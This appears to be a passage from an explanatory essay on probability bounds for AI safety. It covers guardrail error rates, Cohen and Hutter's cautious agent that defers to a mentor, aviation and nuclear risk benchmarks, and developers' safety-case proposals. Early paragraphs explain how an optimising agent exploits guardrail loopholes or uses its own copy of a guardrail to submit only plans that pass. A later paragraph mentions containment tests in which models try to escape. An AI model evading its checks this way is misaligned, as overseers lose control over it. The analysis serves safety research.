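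How the agent chooses among the approved actions matters just as much. Suppose a guardrail screens a million possible business plans, of which 10,000 are harmful, and approves all the safe plans and on average one harmful one. An agent that picked an approved plan at random would pick a harmful one about once in a million times. But if the harmful plans are all more profitable than the safe ones, and the agent picks the most profitable approved plan, it picks a harmful one with probability 63%. The guardrail and its error rate are the same in both cases, so a bound on the average error doesn't cover actions an agent chooses by optimisation.

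Bengio and colleagues made the high-reward arms of their exploding bandit the dangerous ones to imitate situations where what a user wants to maximise, such as profit, conflicts with safety. They also list as an open problem how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since one missing theory can affect many actions. A search might then find no loophole, but an agent that found one could use it repeatedly.

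To keep the chance of a wrong approval below 1% in a search that meets 10,000 harmful actions, the network must miss no more than about one in a million. Limiting the search would be easier. If the guardrail shut the agent down after ten rejections, the agent could propose only about ten harmful actions, and the chance of a wrong approval would be about 0.1% even if the network missed one in 10,000. This doesn't work if the agent has its own copy of the guardrail, because it can discard the plans that the guardrail would reject and submit only the one that passes. An overcautious guardrail would also keep shutting down harmless agents.

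### An agent that assumes the worst and asks for help

A guardrail can be too cautious. In the exploding bandit, the guardrail with the smallest α rejected almost every arm and earned little reward. Blocking a safe action may also prevent the system from ever gathering evidence that the action is safe.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that avoids this by handing some decisions to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 after every action and tries to maximize its total reward, giving later rewards less weight. It keeps a posterior over models of the world and selects the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β between 0 and 1. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

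In the pipe example, the sound-pipe and worn-pipe theories have a combined weight of 96% after one quiet reading. With β = 95%, the agent would ignore the cracked-pipe theory. With β = 97%, it would have to include that theory, and would raise the pressure only if doing so were worthwhile even in a cracked pipe.

At every step, the agent decides whether to ask the mentor. It samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor's behaviour from its posteriors, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's best worst-case value is zero, meaning that every option might be disastrous.

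Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that hasn't happened yet, such as the first time anyone raises the pressure above 50 bar. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ)),

the agent never makes E happen for the first time. Either the mentor does, or nobody does. Here w(μ) is the prior of the true model of the world, μ. The theorem covers the agent's whole lifetime, so the bound doesn't grow with the number of actions.

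To prove it, Cohen and Hutter imagine a second model that copies the true one until E happens, and then gives zero reward forever. The constant c_E is the prior of this copy divided by the prior of the true model. The two models predict the same observations until E happens, so the ratio of their weights stays at c_E until then. The true model rarely loses much weight, by the same inequality that keeps the true theory in the credible set, so the copy rarely loses much weight either. If β is close enough to 1, the agent therefore keeps taking the copy into account, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers any option with a positive value, and asks the mentor if there is none.

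Such copies cause only false alarms in a harm guardrail, but here they provide the protection, even though nobody has told the agent what E is or that it is bad.

But β has to be extremely close to 1. Suppose the true model has a prior of 2⁻²⁰ and describing E takes another 30 bits. For a 99% guarantee, 1 − β must be below about 10⁻¹⁷. Letting the mentor make all the decisions at first, as Cohen and Hutter suggest, can raise w(μ), but it doesn't change c_E, because these early observations don't distinguish the copy from the original. Even if the true model had nearly all the weight, 1 − β would have to be below about 10⁻¹¹.

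The theorem also needs several assumptions:

- The true model must be in the agent's countable set with a prior above zero, and the proof of the agent's long-run performance requires the same of the mentor's policy.
- The set must contain every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory, and a program must be able to recognise E within related limits.
- The rewards the agent actually receives must never fall below some fixed positive amount.
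- The mentor must not cause the catastrophe. Otherwise the theorem says only that the agent didn't start it, and it gives no protection against a second occurrence.

In this theorem, the past and the agent's next action must determine whether an event happens, so E can't be a chance accident, such as a pipe bursting when raising the pressure has a one in a million chance of bursting it. E could instead be "taking an action with more than a one in a million chance of a burst", if a program can recognise such actions. The agent would then leave the first such action to the mentor, but smaller risks would still add up as in TC.

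Asking the mentor also prevents paralysis. When an engineer raises the pressure to 55 bar and the plant keeps running, the next positive reward refutes every model in which rewards would stop at that point. The agent can then consider choosing 55 bar on its own. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero.

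The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the agent gets a reward of 1 for choosing heads and one half for choosing tails, while the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high β is. So even an extremely cautious agent doesn't merely imitate the mentor. This is useful, but it also means that showing the mentor is safe isn't enough to show that the agent is.

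These performance results hold only in the limit. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long the agent takes to catch up, and they explain that guarantees on total lost reward are impossible in general environments because some mistakes are irreversible. The agent can run only with very simple sets of models. Even a low rate of questions could mean a lot of work for the mentor, since a system that takes a billion actions and asks about one in 10,000 needs 100,000 decisions.

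Cohen and Hutter object to having a person watch the agent and intervene, though this might seem to take less effort than having a mentor act. They argue that a person may not recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, but would be very unlikely to stumble into it themselves. This is a good reason to let the mentor act, at least for tasks that people can do themselves. For a task that no person has ever done, the mentor's own choices could be dangerous too.

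### Aviation and nuclear power

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), quantitative risk modelling is best practice in safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Littlewood and Strigini quote a requirement for airliners of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

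The table shows the threshold C that an AI system would need to match these levels if it took a billion actions a day for a year. The table leaves out δ, which would use up part of the allowed risk.

| Level of total risk | Probability per year of continuous operation | Required C |
|---|---|---|
| 1% per year | 1 in 100 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Nuclear benchmark | 1 in 10,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Aviation requirement | about 1 in 114,000 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

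Most answers from a language model couldn't cause a catastrophe, so meeting the required thresholds is less hopeless than it looks. If only 1,000 actions a day could cause one, and the rest carried no risk, matching the nuclear benchmark would take a C of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Somebody would still have to show that the other actions are harmless, and a single overlooked category could account for all the risk the benchmark allows.

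δ also has to be small. To match the nuclear benchmark, it must be below 10⁻⁴, so with a true theory of 20 bits, α must be below about 10⁻¹⁰.

The comparison also depends on what counts as harm. The aviation figure is for one aircraft and the nuclear figure for one reactor, and each limits a fairly familiar kind of accident. A single AI model may run in millions of places at once, and the same error could affect all of them. People might reasonably demand a lower probability for the loss of human control over AI than they accept for an accident at one reactor, and they might accept a much higher probability for minor injuries.

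Engineers in both industries support their figures with models, component data and operating experience. These figures depend on assumptions too, but the engineers know far more about how pumps and turbines fail than anyone knows about how a new AI model might fail.

### What developers and regulators ask for

The main requirements and proposals of 2025 and 2026 don't set a maximum probability of harm for frontier AI. No developer appears to have published a proven bound on the probability that a frontier model causes a catastrophe.

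The European Union published its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Bengio was one of the chairs who drafted its safety and security chapter, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Under the chapter's text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies should estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The estimate can be a range of percentages or a word such as "moderate".

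Companies that sign the code define their own risk tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and justify why they consider the risk in each case acceptable. They must add a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The code mentions "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" only as one example of a possible safety measure, so a company could comply without calculating C, T or δ.

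The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, summarises the scientific evidence for governments and doesn't set limits.

Developers have moved towards safety cases instead. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In 2024, Anthropic wrote that such an argument should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe, but also that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety is "probably infeasible". These statements are compatible, because a developer could prove a bound like δ + TC under stated assumptions and use evidence to argue that the assumptions hold. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warned that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities.

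In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines describe safeguards and procedures but don't give a maximum probability of harm. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they also leave out deployment, which is where T becomes largest.

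Under one part of the proposal, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. Like the committee whose most alarmed member decides, this is more cautious than a majority vote, but it helps only if at least one manager recognises the danger.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from there to the public. If each layer failed 1% of the time and the failures were independent, all four would fail together once in 100 million times. But if there were a 0.1% chance of something that defeats all four, the risk of them failing together would be at least 0.1%, or 100,000 times higher. OpenAI says it tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. These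 tests may reveal shared weaknesses but can't show that none are left.

Other proposals would limit what models can do. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. The limits would be based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other tests. A perplexity limit wouldn't measure how likely a model is to cause harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code.

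The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) had already criticised an earlier OpenAI policy proposal for being much vaguer about measurement methods, threshold definitions and which institutions would assess models than about its plan for federal rules to override state ones.
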